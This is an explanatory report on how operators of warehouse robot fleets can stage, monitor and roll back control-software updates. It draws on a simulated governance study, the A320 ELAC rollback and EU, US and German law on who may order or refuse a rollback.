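In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested these stages together on a simulated robot arm that grasps, aligns and places objects. Each skill is a separate module with its own versions. A new version passes through seven stages: registration, compatibility checks, isolated trials in a sandbox, a shadow run, conditional activation, monitoring, and rollback with a record for later audit.

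The software checks a new version's compatibility in four areas: interface, policy, behaviour and recovery. The interface check compares inputs, outputs and dependencies to see whether the rest of the system can still call the module. The policy check looks at permissions and whether the current operating rules still cover everything the new version can do. The behaviour check compares success, duration, retries, rule violations, anomalies and recoveries between the old and new versions. The recovery check determines whether the system could still abort safely, fall back on another module or return to the old version if the new one failed.

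For each of the three skills, the researchers built six good upgrades and eight faulty ones. Some faulty versions changed their input format, and others required wider permissions, made the robot move more aggressively or weakened recovery. The compatibility checks stopped 18 of the 24 faulty versions and accepted all 18 good ones. The six that got through had small defects, such as a rise in anomalies just under the threshold, and later stages caught them. According to the published scores, the recovery check stopped no versions at this stage.

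The main experiment compared three ways of handling a series of upgrades. These are the averages for the final round over 15 runs.

| Measure | Never upgrade | Upgrade immediately | Governed upgrade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | 65.5% | 72.9% | 67.4% |
| Activated versions that led to unsafe behaviour | 0% | 60.0% | 0% |
| Episodes that broke or nearly broke a rule | 10.2% | 28.2% | 9.4% |

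The difference in unsafe activations is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.003), but the difference in task success could be (p = 0.094). On average, immediate upgrading gained 7.4 points over never upgrading, and governed upgrading gained 1.9, about a quarter as much. These averages don't support Qin and colleagues' conclusion that governance preserves most of the benefit of upgrading, although the results varied too widely between runs for either figure to be precise.

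The 60 per cent mainly reflects how many faults the researchers planted, because immediate upgrading installs every version that arrives, and 24 of the 42 versions in the pool (57 per cent) were faulty by design. A manufacturer that tests its models before offering them would presumably send out far fewer faulty ones. The zero is more informative because it means that no planted fault passed every stage in these runs.

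Of the regressions that the sandbox or the shadow run detected in the experiment, 40 per cent appeared only in the shadow run. The sandbox missed every case of unstable retrying, which depended on the timing of live inputs. The researchers calculated that unsafe activations would rise from zero to 6.2 per cent without the shadow run, 10.4 per cent without monitoring and 16.7 per cent with only the static interface and policy checks. They derived these figures largely from the full system's records instead of running each reduced version from the start.

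After activation, the researchers disturbed the simulated arm with sensor noise, motor delays and unfamiliar objects. Rollback restored safe operation in 79.8 per cent of these cases according to the abstract, or 79.6 per cent according to the results.

All of this was simulated, including the "live" inputs to the shadow run, so the 40 per cent depends on how the researchers made live conditions differ from the sandbox. They also designed both the faults and the checks meant to catch them, a weakness they acknowledge. The abstract and main results give 15 random seeds and six rounds of upgrades, but the methods section gives five seeds and eight rounds. In another experiment, the system reportedly caught every faulty version yet had a "false accept" rate of 54 to 64 per cent, which is impossible under the paper's own definition. The accompanying text suggests that this figure is the share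 of good versions rejected. If so, a site with settings strict enough for work near people would reject more than half of its useful updates.

The experiment is good evidence that the stages catch different faults, but weak evidence of how many they would catch in a warehouse. It used a single robot arm, so it couldn't test the next stage, in which some robots in a fleet get the new version before others.

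### How much a first group can detect

A first group is the earliest stage at which the new model's movements affect real aisles and people. The more hours the group works, the more likely it is to reveal a fault. If a fault occurs on average *p* times per robot-hour, independently and at a constant rate, the chance of seeing it at least once in *N* robot-hours is 1 − e^(−*pN*). Ten robots working 48 hours each accumulate 480 robot-hours. They would almost certainly reveal a fault that occurs once per 100 robot-hours, but they have only a 38 per cent chance of revealing one that occurs once per 1,000. Raising that chance to 95 per cent takes about 3,000 robot-hours.

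If *n* independent trials pass without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, because a higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95 per cent of the time. After 300 pick-ups without a failure, the true failure rate could still be 1 per cent.

In the hypothetical fleet, 270 robots are due to receive model 4.2, and each works 16 hours a day. If the older camera mounts are spread evenly, 45 of these robots work in each warehouse.

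| Robots on the new model | Robot-hours per day | Days for a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 1,000 hours | Days for one that occurs once in 10,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 160 | 19 | 187 |
| 45 (one warehouse) | 720 | 4 | 42 |
| 270 (all six) | 4,320 | Less than 1 | 7 |

No operator will keep ten robots on trial for half a year, so the rarest dangerous movements that earlier stages missed will appear only after wide release. Staging limits the harm after a fault first occurs, but doesn't change the average number of robot-hours before then. If staff need a full working day to recognise a once-in-1,000-hours fault and halt the release, 270 robots will repeat it about four times in that time, whereas ten robots probably won't repeat it at all. If a fault strikes every machine at once, as CrowdStrike's did, the operator loses ten robots for the morning instead of 270.

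The choice of robots matters as much as their number. CISA advises manufacturers to consider differences in hardware, firmware, settings and geography as well as the number of devices. Suppose nobody had noticed that 4.2 works badly with the older camera mount, which 30 of the 300 robots have. Ten robots picked at random would include none of those 30 about one time in three. Choosing several robots with each mount avoids that. Spreading the group over all six warehouses would also expose differences between buildings, but staff at every site would then need training before the first day. Two warehouses with different floors and lighting may be a reasonable compromise.

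Measuring ordinary performance with a first group takes much less time. An engineer needs roughly 1,500 tasks on each model to have the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 95 and 97 per cent. Ten robots each finishing 20 tasks an hour would do that in a day. A week is safer because jobs on the same robot and shift resemble each other, and it also covers the night shift and the busiest day.

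### Wider release and monitoring

The operator should write down what would stop the release before the first group of robots receives it, because limits agreed in advance are harder to argue away when a release is behind schedule. CISA recommends setting thresholds for acceptable error rates, naming a chain of people to call and possibly adding a mechanism that halts the rollout automatically.

The thresholds have to cover more than throughput. Qin and colleagues describe a hypothetical gripper update that increases force by 40 per cent and drops an alignment check before each grasp. The robot works faster and succeeds more often, and no single grasp breaks a rule. Yet anomalies rise from 5 to 18 per cent of attempts, and the rollback procedure relied on the missing check. An operator who watched only speed and success would have sent this version to every robot. In practice, warehouse managers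 tend to have better figures for throughput than for near misses.

The versions are easier to compare if some robots in the same warehouse stay on 4.1 for now. If both groups slow down in the same week, the cause is probably the site and not the model. But people on the floor then have to work among robots that behave in two different ways.

Staging, like slow approval, can delay an urgent repair. Running the repair on the first group for a few days might be enough to rule out common faults, and the robots still waiting for it could operate under lower speed limits in the meantime. CISA likewise suggests that manufacturers consider a different pace for urgent security fixes, and warns that customers who habitually stay a version behind may miss important repairs.

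Monitoring continues after the last robot has switched to the new version, because only the whole fleet works enough hours to reveal the rarest faults. The change request for 4.2 schedules a review after 30 days, when 270 robots will have worked about 130,000 robot-hours on the new model. If nobody has recorded a dangerous movement by then, the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate of such movements is about one in 43,000 robot-hours, provided that staff and software would have noticed one. The bound applies only to the conditions of those 30 days, so a review in spring is weak evidence about December, when temporary staff fill the aisles.

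## How does a rollback work, and when does it fail?

Suppose monitoring reveals a dangerous movement after part of the fleet has been updated to control model 4.2, and the operator wants to return those robots to 4.1. The rollback could take an hour or a week, depending mostly on what engineers did before the update.

### Two copies of the software

Many connected machines have room for two complete copies of their software, in separate areas of storage called partitions or slots. Slot A holds the version in use. The robot writes an update to slot B while it keeps working from A, so a connection that drops halfway through the download does not affect the version in use.

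The robot's bootloader, a small start-up program, checks the software file's digital signature before the new version starts. The manufacturer produces the signature from the file with a secret key, and the bootloader checks it with a matching public key. Any change to the file makes the check fail. A valid signature shows who issued the file and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the version is good or recent.

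The robot has to restart to change slots, and it can't steer or control a gripper during the restart, so it needs to reach a safe physical state first. The fleet manager stops assigning it jobs, and the robot sets down its load and parks clear of aisles and fire exits. A stationary cart is mostly harmless, but an arm holding a box by suction may drop it when the vacuum controller restarts, and a humanoid may fall over.

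In *How are you handling firmware updates on fleet robots without bricking one?*, a thread on the Open Robotics forum, engineers replying to hadiaali discuss the restart. One of them boots the robot into the new version but keeps the old one as the default, so a robot that loses power comes back on the old version. A command makes the new version the default only after tests have passed. If the new software freezes, it stops resetting a timer called a watchdog, which then restarts the processor, and the bootloader returns to the old version in slot A.

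On a warehouse robot, the health check might confirm that every sensor delivers fresh data, that the robot can locate itself on the map and reach the fleet manager, and that the safety settings still have the approved checksum. A check lasting a few minutes can catch a model that won't load, but it is far too short to reliably catch a fault that occurs once in 1,000 hours. A person or a monitoring program has to order the rollback for such a fault later.

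By then the robot may have overwritten the old copy. If the manufacturer issues a small patch, 4.2.1, ten days after 4.2, the robot writes it over 4.1, and the "previous version" on board is now 4.2, which has the same fault. A manufacturer that releases a model every month could erase 4.1 at about the time the operator finishes its 30-day review of 4.2. The operator is safer keeping signed copies of approved versions on a server at each site.

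A rollback can also fail because of files outside the two slots. Maps, zones and settings often sit in a shared area so that they survive updates. If a faulty map crashes the software in slot B, the software in slot A will read the same map after the restart and may crash too. Robots with two slots could still suffer a failure like CrowdStrike's unless they also keep the previous map and settings.

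The microcontrollers, the small processors that run the motors, are often harder to restore than the main computer. hadiaali can update and roll back the main computers over the air, but every change to the microcontrollers' firmware requires someone to plug in a cable, which is a nuisance with three robots and takes a full day with thirty. At that pace, a technician would need most of two days for the 50 robots in one warehouse of the hypothetical fleet. Replies to hadiaali recommend having two firmware slots on the microcontroller as well, which uses half its program memory, and having the main computer send the firmware over an internal link. This is practitioners' advice, not a measured result, and one contributor who favours the design says he hasn't yet used it in production.

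### A legal model from road vehicles

UN Regulation No. 156 (R156; UNECE, 2021) already requires carmakers to provide for updates that fail. It applies to cars, goods vehicles, trailers and agricultural vehicles, but not to warehouse robots. According to the software company itemis, it became mandatory for new vehicle types in July 2022 and for all new vehicles in July 2024.

For wireless updates, the regulation requires the manufacturer to ensure that a vehicle can restore the previous version or enter a safe state after a failed or interrupted update. The vehicle may start an update only if it has enough power to complete the update and to recover from a failure. An update that needs skilled work, such as recalibrating a sensor, can proceed only if a qualified person is present or in control of the process. Before issuing an update, the manufacturer must check it against the last known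 hardware and software of the target vehicles. After the update, the vehicle's user must be able to find out whether it succeeded. The definition of a user includes a fleet manager's staff.

A robot operator could copy most of this into a purchase contract, with two additions. First, the contract should require restoration wherever it is technically possible. The word "or" lets a manufacturer comply by leaving the vehicle safely parked, which may be acceptable for one car, but a warehouse with 45 parked robots can't ship its orders. Second, the operator should ask for a period, perhaps 90 days, in which the manufacturer must keep the earlier version available and supported, because the duty to restore covers only updates that fail or stop partway, not those that install correctly and then cause problems.

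### The A320 rollback of November 2025

The best-documented forced rollback of a fleet involved software that had installed correctly. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air and clear weather when its nose pitched down. The US accident record, *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026), lists minor injuries to 22 of the 124 people on board. According to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the French accident investigation agency BEA, the pitch-down lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. It probably occurred while control was switching between two of the elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which move the surfaces that pitch and roll the aircraft.

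The problem first appeared to be a single broken part, and by 5 November technicians had replaced one ELAC and the aircraft was flying again, according to AirlineGeeks' *A320's Sudden Descent Linked to Faulty Computer* (2025). Airbus's investigation then found that one type of ELAC was vulnerable to solar flares when it ran a software standard called L104, according to the Airbus alert quoted by The Air Current. Radiation can flip individual bits in a computer's memory, and the Belgian solar research centre SIDC explains that such flips can cause errors of this kind if the computer doesn't handle them properly. EASA (2026), the EU's aviation safety regulator, attributes the susceptibility to a software update, but its formal order calls the computer's malfunction only a possible contributing factor in the JetBlue incident.

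On 28 November, Airbus alerted airlines, and the European and American regulators issued emergency directives. Airlines had to return the ELACs on every aircraft with an affected configuration to an earlier standard, L103+, before the aircraft's next flight. An airline could still make up to three flights to reach a place where technicians could do the work, but without passengers and not on routes far from a diversion airport. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimates three hours of labour per aircraft, costing $255. The American order applied to 2,007 aircraft, of which about 550 had the affected configuration.

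Technicians could reverse the update between flights if the computer accepted new software in place. IndiGo had fixed nearly all of its roughly 200 affected aircraft by the next morning without cancelling a flight, according to ch-aviation (2025). Avianca, by contrast, stopped selling tickets until 8 December. Some older aircraft had computers that could not be updated in place, so technicians had to replace the whole unit with one that contained the older version. Unnamed sources told Fortune that about 1,000 jets would need new hardware (*Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident*, 2025). But by 1 December, fewer than 100 of the roughly 6,000 potentially affected aircraft still needed work, according to Airbus (2025). Either the estimate of 1,000 was too high or airlines found replacement computers quickly.

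More than seven months after the emergency order, EASA replaced it with *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which still bans L104 but no longer requires L103+. Airlines may now install any later ELAC that Airbus approves, provided it isn't one of the affected units. They also have seven days from the directive's effective date to amend the flight manuals of the aircraft concerned, so a rollback can change what people need to know as well as what the machine does.

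The rollback order came 29 days after the incident, but most of the aircraft were ready within three days of the order. That speed required an older version that people had good reason to trust. L103+ had flown before, and Airbus had determined that the vulnerability came from the combination with L104. A robot operator whose fault appears a few days after an update can't assume the update caused it, because the fault may have been in the old version too, or in a map that changed the same week.

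Technicians could also change the ELACs without changing the aircraft's other computers, and each combination of hardware and software had its own part number. Even so, identifying the affected aircraft was not simple. American Airlines first counted about 340, then 209 after Airbus clarified the criteria, and Airbus revised its alert twice by the end of the following day. Turkish Airlines needed to change only eight of its 177 Airbus narrowbodies, but an airline without good records would have had to inspect all of its Airbus narrowbodies. Aviation regulators also had the power to order the change, and whether anyone has such power over robots is a separate question.

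The allowance for ferry flights would suit robots as well. If every robot on a faulty version stops where it stands, some will block aisles. The operator could let each one make a single trip to a parking area, empty and at walking pace, while a staff member watches.

### When the old version no longer fits

The aircraft had hardly changed by the time the ELACs went back in. In a warehouse, an update may have changed the data, the fleet manager or the building's map by the time someone wants to reverse it. Qin and colleagues simulated a robot without a warehouse, and about one in five rollbacks still failed.

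Changes to data formats are a common cause of failed rollbacks. Suppose new navigation software stores each zone as a polygon instead of a rectangle and converts the existing file when it first starts. The older software can't read polygons, so after a rollback it may fail to start or, worse, start without any zones. Engineers can avoid this by keeping a copy of the unconverted file, although the copy will lack any zones that staff added after the update. They can also release software that reads both formats first, and switch to the new format only in a later release.

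Calibration data is easier to overlook. These measurements are specific to one robot, such as the exact angle of a camera, so a manufacturer can't restore them from a generic software image. *Installing AMR software*, from the robot maker OTTO Motors, warns that a fresh installation loses the hardware calibration data unless someone has backed it up by hand. A technician who wipes a robot to return it to a known version may therefore leave it steering slightly wrong. Recalibrating one robot is routine, but it would be hard to do for 135 robots on a Friday night.

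OTTO Motors also states that a robot's software version must match its fleet manager's. The operator therefore can't roll back one robot and watch it for a day, because that robot could no longer work under the updated fleet manager. The fleet manager and every robot at the site have to change versions together. This removes part of the benefit of staging changes within a site, and it means that someone also has to restore the fleet manager's database.

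A rollback should normally leave the current map in place, after someone has checked that the older software can use it. If staff moved a row of racking last Tuesday, restoring all of last Monday's files would send robots along an aisle that no longer exists. The scanner would probably stop them, but they would get no work done. Zones and safety settings should normally stay in place too, after the same check, unless one of them caused the problem.

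The new version may also have arranged goods in a way that doesn't suit the old one. If model 4.2 has spent a week placing pallets closer together than 4.1 can handle, robots that return to 4.1 will struggle with those pallets until staff move them. Restoring a backup won't move the pallets, so operators should ask before an update whether the new version will leave anything in the building that the old one can't deal with.

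### Protection that blocks old versions

An old version may also contain a security hole that has since become public. The version's signature is still valid because the manufacturer issued it, so an attacker who can install software on a robot could reinstall the old version and exploit the hole. Security engineers call this a downgrade attack. They block it with anti-rollback protection, which is designed to stop anyone from reinstalling an old version, including a safety manager who may need to.

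Rollback protection usually relies on a security number in each software image. The robot stores a minimum number in memory that software can't reset to a lower value. When the robot starts, the bootloader rejects any image whose number is below that minimum. Suppose navigation build 7.3.1 has security number 5, and build 7.4.0 fixes a vulnerability and has number 6. Once the robot has raised its stored minimum to 6, it will not run 7.3.1 again, even if the old copy is intact in the other slot and the manufacturer wants to restore it.

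R156 requires protection against invalid updates and a way to recover from failed ones, but it doesn't specify whether an old version with a known security hole counts as invalid. A manufacturer could block all older versions and still meet the recovery requirement by putting the vehicle into a safe state after a failed update.

Engineers can greatly reduce the conflict by raising the security number only when a release closes a serious hole, which keeps most rollbacks possible. Control models and navigation software can have separate numbers, since retraining a model seldom has anything to do with network security. The robot can also wait to raise its minimum until the new version has passed its trial period. Until then, an attacker can still reopen the old hole by downgrading the robot, so the delay should be a few days for a hole that attackers are already using and could be several weeks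 for an obscure one.

When the minimum security number has already risen, the manufacturer can repair the old version instead of reinstalling it. It adds the security fix to 7.3.1 and issues the result as 7.3.2, with security number 6. The bootloader accepts the file, and the robots drive as they did before. This is probably the best answer for a fleet, but the manufacturer has to build and test the repaired version, and few will do that overnight unless they have prepared it in advance. An operator could ask the manufacturer to supply a patched copy of the previous version with every security release that raises the minimum.

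The manufacturer can also sign a permission to downgrade, which allows particular robots, listed by serial number, to run a particular old version until a stated date. These permissions are useful in an emergency, but anyone who steals the signing key can reopen old security holes across the fleet. Two people should have to approve each permission, and robots running the old version should have no network connection except to the fleet manager.

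### Rolling back or fixing forward

Instead of rolling back, developers can fix forward, which means leaving the new version in place until they release another without the fault. They often prefer this, especially when they think they have found the cause. But unlike the old version, which already has a record in service, the corrected one still needs testing, and people who write a correction under pressure can introduce another fault.

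Suppose 135 robots at three warehouses in the hypothetical fleet run model 4.2. At the rate assumed earlier, one dangerous movement in 10,000 robot-hours, a forward fix that takes two weeks would allow about three more, whereas a rollback tonight would allow almost none. But a rollback would also give up the two percentage points that 4.2 gained in tasks done without help. At 20 tasks an hour over a 16-hour day, the robots do 43,200 tasks a day, so a person would have to walk up to a robot and help on about 860 more of them. Most of those visits are harmless, but they add to the time that people spend close to machines. Rolling back is still clearly right if the movement could crush someone, but it may not be if a robot occasionally scrapes a pallet.

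Fixing forward is the better choice if the old version has the same fault or a security hole that attackers are already using, or if nobody can convert the data back. It can also be quicker when the fault is in a setting that an engineer can correct in a minute. Some research aims to make forward fixes easier on small processors. *Patchlings* (2026), for example, deals with hotpatching, which changes firmware in place, for automotive microcontrollers. Sometimes the operator can put off both a rollback and a forward fix. If robots running version 4.2 misbehave only when they approach pallets from the walkway side, the operator can forbid that approach in the fleet manager and choose between them later.

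The A320 case used both methods. Airlines went back to L103+ within days, and the July directive later allowed newer versions without the fault. The rollback dealt with the danger and gave engineers time to work on a lasting fix. For a serious fault, rolling back first and fixing the software afterward is hard to improve on.

Some operators avoid the choice by not updating at all. *Why U.S. airlines balked at adopting Boeing's latest 737 Max software versions* (Ostrower, 2026) reports that numerous bugs have led U.S. airlines to avoid new versions of the aircraft's flight-management software. An operator that waits never has to reverse a bad update, but it misses repairs, as CISA warns, and the longer it waits, the more changes arrive at once when it does update.

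### Three sites updated, three not

Suppose the operator has updated both Ohio warehouses and one of the German ones when staff in Ohio see robots swing long pallets across a marked walkway. The other three warehouses are due for the update next week. Suppose also that model 4.2 needed a newer navigation build, which in turn needed a newer fleet manager. The 30 robots with older camera mounts stayed on model 4.1, but half of them work at updated sites, so those 15 had to take the new navigation build. The fleet now runs three different combinations of software.

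| Robots | Control model | Navigation build | Fleet manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| 135 with newer mounts, at updated sites | 4.2 | 7.4.0 | 12 |
| 15 with older mounts, at updated sites | 4.1 | 7.4.0 | 12 |
| 150 at the other three sites | 4.1 | 7.3.1 | 11 |

Every staged release puts a fleet in several states, so this isn't necessarily a problem. The risk comes from untested combinations. Three components with two versions each can form eight combinations, and this fleet has used three. Someone replying to hadiaali blames mixed versions for most of the mysterious faults that wake engineers at 2 a.m., and recommends building and shipping the parts of a release only as a tested set.

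The operator first cancels next week's release and switches off automatic updates, because otherwise a robot that has just returned to 4.1 may download 4.2 again overnight. Someone then lists the affected robots using the versions they report rather than the release plan, since a robot may have missed the update or moved to another site. The list should include machines in the repair shop.

A full rollback, one of two options, restores model 4.1, build 7.3.1 and fleet manager 11 at the three updated sites. All 300 robots would then have the configuration that the other three warehouses still use every day. But the robots' software must match the fleet manager, so each updated warehouse has to stop completely, perhaps for two hours, and staff must re-enter any zones they have changed since the update. A full rollback also reverts the 15 robots with older mounts, although nothing is wrong with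 them.

The operator could instead replace only the control model. This is faster, and the robots can take turns. If each replacement takes 20 minutes and each site changes nine robots at a time, all 45 robots with the faulty model at a site are back on 4.1 in 100 minutes, while at least 41 of the site's 50 robots keep working. Across the three sites, the robots still waiting would run the faulty model for about 90 robot-hours. If the fault occurs once in 10,000 robot-hours, the chance of another dangerous movement in that time is about 1 per cent. If it occurs once in 1,000 robot-hours, the chance is about 9 per cent, and the operator should park all 135 robots before starting.

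The weakness of this method is that model 4.1 has run on build 7.4.0 only with the older camera mount. It will probably work with the newer one, but nobody has checked. Engineers had to test that combination for the 15 robots before the release, and including a few robots with newer mounts would have taken perhaps another day. If they had done so, replacing the model alone would be the better choice. Since they didn't, they could try the model on one parked robot at each site, then in an empty aisle, and do the full rollback if anything looks wrong. If build 7.4.0 raised the minimum security number, the full rollback won't be available unless the manufacturer has a repaired version of 7.3.1 ready.

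Staff need to hear about the rollback before the robots move again. Under 4.2, a stuck robot reverses before it calls for help, and people at the updated sites have learned to stand clear behind it. Under 4.1, it stays put and waits for them. The operator should also add 4.2 to a list of banned versions that the fleet manager checks whenever a robot connects, much as the aviation directives forbade airlines to reinstall L104. A robot that returns from repair in March with 4.2 still on its disk would then stay parked until someone installs a permitted version.

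## Who may order, refuse or demand a rollback?

The operator in the example of three updated warehouses may be unable to return its robots to control model 4.1 whenever it chooses, although the example assumed it could. The manufacturer may object or may have stopped supporting 4.1, and staff at the German sites may have a legal say. A rollback right is legal or contractual authority over such a decision. It consists of four powers, which one party rarely holds together: to order a rollback, to refuse or postpone an update, to keep an old version supported, and to restart the robots afterwards.

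| Power | Manufacturer | Operator | Regulator | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order a rollback | If the contract allows it | For its own robots, if a usable old version exists | Directly in aviation; less directly for warehouse robots | No general power |
| Refuse or postpone an update | Can withhold a release | Depends on the contract | Can ban a version in aviation | German works councils, for some changes |
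| Keep an old version supported | Decides, within the contract and security law | Only by contract | EU law sets a support period for the product, not for each version | None |
| Restart after a rollback | Advises, unless the contract gives it more | Decides, as the employer | Decides, if it has prohibited use | German works councils, if safety rules change |

The manufacturer has more power in practice than the table suggests, because the robots accept only software it has signed. If it won't supply a signed file that the robot accepts, an operator with a contractual right to version 4.1 still can't install it, and any damages would come too late to solve the warehouse's immediate problem. The operator controls the building's network, so it can keep an update out by blocking the connection to the manufacturer, unless the robots depend on a fleet manager that the manufacturer hosts.

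### Aviation directives and vehicle recalls

Aviation regulators can order a rollback. The order that returned A320 computers to an older version was an airworthiness directive, a binding rule about an unsafe condition in one type of aircraft. The FAA addressed it to owners and operators, not to Airbus, and it took effect for each on the day they received it. The agency skipped the usual public comment period because of the danger. An airline that wanted to solve the problem another way needed the agency's approval for an "alternative method of compliance".

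The agency could issue the directive without proving what had caused the JetBlue incident. It found that the unsafe condition was likely to exist or develop on other aircraft of the same design, and US law lets it prescribe whatever practices it finds necessary for safety in air commerce. The directive also determined who could return an aircraft to service, since an affected aircraft could not carry passengers until technicians had replaced or modified the computers.

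Vehicle recalls put the main duty on the manufacturer instead. Under US law, a carmaker that finds a safety defect must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), notify owners and repair the defect free of charge. If the carmaker denies the defect, NHTSA can investigate, hear the company's arguments and order a recall. The repair can be a software update, as in recalls by the robotaxi company Zoox. Federal law doesn't oblige private owners to bring their cars in, and many never do. However, rental companies with 35 or more cars may not rent out a recalled car until it has been repaired. That rule is the closer precedent for robots, because a fleet owner can be expected to keep track of its machines.

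No American agency appears to have a comparable power over warehouse robots. NHTSA's power covers vehicles made mainly for public roads, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission's covers consumer products. OSHA regulates employers, so it could cite the operator of the two Ohio warehouses for a hazard and set a deadline for removing it, but it couldn't order the manufacturer to withdraw model 4.2 from other customers. If the employer contests the citation in good faith, the time allowed for the fix doesn't start until the case ends. Even when the danger is imminent, OSHA has to ask a federal court to make an unwilling employer stop.

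California's inspectors can act faster. They may prohibit the use of a machine that presents an imminent hazard to employees and attach a notice to it that only they may remove. They therefore control restarts at the two Californian sites, and they don't need to know which software version is at fault.

In Germany, two kinds of authority could intervene. Market surveillance authorities, which police products sold in the EU, can require a manufacturer to correct, withdraw or recall a dangerous machine. Labour inspectors can order an employer to take particular measures and can forbid the use of the equipment if the employer doesn't comply. A rollback could satisfy either kind of order. The A320 directive could identify aircraft by their approved combinations of hardware and software, but no public authority keeps a list of which robots run model 4.2. An authority that needed to act quickly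 would have to rely on the manufacturer's or operator's records, or stop every robot of that make.

### Security updates under EU law

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets cybersecurity duties for makers of products with digital elements, which include connected robots. The duties to report vulnerabilities and incidents have applied since 11 September 2026, and the rest will apply from 11 December 2027, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's briefing *EU Cyber Resilience Act*. Products already on the market by the later date are exempt from most of the Act unless they are later changed in a way the Act defines as substantial. The hypothetical fleet's 300 existing robots may therefore never benefit from the Act, but their replacements would.

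Annex I of the Act gives users a limited power to refuse updates. Where automatic security updates are applicable, the manufacturer must enable them by default but provide an easy way to opt out. It must also let users postpone an update temporarily, which is roughly what a warehouse needs in its busiest week. But according to recital 56, the requirements on automatic updates don't apply where users wouldn't reasonably expect such updates, especially in industrial environments where an update could interfere with operations. The manufacturer must still tell users about vulnerabilities and make the fixes available without delay.

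Recitals guide the interpretation of a law but create no duties. This one seems based on the assumption that industrial users install updates themselves and so don't need an opt-out. An operator whose manufacturer pushes updates automatically could argue that the reason for the exemption no longer holds and the opt-out must apply. The manufacturer could reply that the whole requirement, including the opt-out, doesn't apply. The operator could also cite another line in Annex I, which requires programs and settings to be protected against modification "not authorised by the user". But that line is mainly about tampering, and a customer who has signed a contract accepting automatic updates has probably authorised them. The contract should state whether the operator may refuse automatic updates.

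The Act is more useful against bundling, because it requires manufacturers to provide security updates separately from functionality updates where this is technically feasible. Users then don't have to accept new functions to fix a vulnerability. In the hypothetical fleet, the manufacturer should therefore offer the security fix in navigation build 7.4.0 without control model 4.2. This is clearly feasible, since the 15 robots with older camera mounts at the updated sites already run model 4.1 on that build. An operator could then refuse 4.2 without leaving a known vulnerability unpatched. A manufacturer that builds its model and navigation software as a single program could more easily claim that separate updates aren't feasible.

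The Act doesn't always require manufacturers to fix old software versions. They must handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter, and keep each security update available for at least ten years. But after releasing a substantially modified version of a software product, a manufacturer may limit fixes to the latest version if users can move to it free of charge and without additional costs to adjust their hardware and software environment. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the European Commission's draft guidance allowed manufacturers to use this exception even if it shortens support for earlier versions. The Act permits archives of historical versions but doesn't require them.

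The condition about costs could protect the 30 robots with older camera mounts. If they need new mounts to run 4.2 properly, the upgrade isn't free, and the manufacturer would struggle to justify ending security fixes for 4.1 on those robots. This argument doesn't extend to the other 270. The operator would have to repeat its risk assessment and retrain staff for them too, but the Act mentions only costs relating to the hardware and software environment. A recital reproduced by SpringLex (2024) gives the example of a desktop operating system upgrade that needs no faster processor or extra memory. It is unclear whether a control model supplied inside a robot counts as a "software product" for this purpose.

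### Unwanted changes and harmful ones

Consumers have a better defence against unwanted changes than businesses do. Article 19 of EU Directive 2019/770, on digital content and digital services, applies when a supplier wants to change a continuing service beyond what is needed to keep it working as promised. The contract must allow the change and give a valid reason for it, the consumer must not pay extra, and the supplier must give clear notice. If the change harms the consumer's use of the service more than slightly, the consumer may end the contract free of charge within 30 days. This right to end the contract does not apply if the supplier lets the consumer keep the unmodified version at no extra cost and that version still works as promised.

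A logistics company is not a consumer, so it can't use Article 19 unless national law extends the protection to businesses. The directive also excludes software that comes with goods under a sales contract, so a consumer who buys a robot vacuum cleaner can't invoke Article 19 against an update to the built-in software either. An operator can still copy Article 19's terms into a contract, especially the choice between ending the contract and keeping the old version.

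The new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, affects who pays when an update injures someone, but it doesn't let anyone refuse an update. It covers products placed on the EU market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software as a product. A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on the market. Article 11 removes this defence when the defect comes from a software update within the manufacturer's control, or from the lack of an update needed to maintain safety. If a manufacturer sells a robot in 2027 and sends it a new control model in 2028 that makes it crush a worker's foot, the manufacturer can't escape liability by proving that the robot was safe when it was sold.

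Refusing an update can move some of the responsibility to the operator. According to the directive's recitals, a manufacturer should not be liable for the lack of a safety update that it supplied but the owner failed to install. The operator may then have to explain, as the employer, why it left the fault in place. It should record its reasons for refusing an update as carefully as its reasons for accepting one.

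Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, and it excludes damage to property used only for professional purposes. The operator therefore can't use it to recover the cost of broken pallets or a lost week of orders. The manufacturer and operator also can't agree to reduce an injured worker's claim under the directive. They can only agree by contract how to share the cost.

### Leased robots

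The manufacturer usually owns robots supplied under a lease or as a service, so it is in a strong position to decide what software they run, unless the contract restricts it. The Robotics & Automation News account of the agreement between GXO and Apptronik doesn't cover who chooses the software version, whether GXO may refuse an update, or how long Apptronik must support an old version. Companies seldom publish such contracts in full, so it is unclear how many let operators choose the version.

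The agreed safety targets give GXO some indirect influence. If a new version made the robots' safety results worse, GXO could decline to take more robots. But this influence works over months and concerns future robots, so it doesn't help a site manager who wants a faulty version rolled back tonight.

Payment terms can give the manufacturer a reason to cooperate with a quick rollback. If the operator pays only for hours in which robots are available, the manufacturer loses income whenever a bad version keeps them parked. A company that has bought its robots outright lacks this leverage. However, availability payments could also tempt the manufacturer to keep a doubtful version running, so the contract should exclude hours on a version that either party has suspended.

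### What workers can demand

German employees can elect a works council. Under the Works Constitution Act, the employer must inform and consult the council in good time about planned technical equipment and working methods, including the use of AI. The employer also needs the council's agreement on some matters, including technology capable of monitoring employees' behaviour or performance, and rules for preventing accidents where the law leaves the employer a choice. If the two sides can't agree on one of these matters, a conciliation committee decides.

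A works council's say over a robot update depends on what the update does. Robot cameras can record how fast people work, so an update that adds or extends such recording probably needs the council's agreement. New instructions for freeing a stuck robot might need it too. If a retrained model changes neither the recording nor the instructions, the employer may only have to inform and consult the council, and may not have to do even that.

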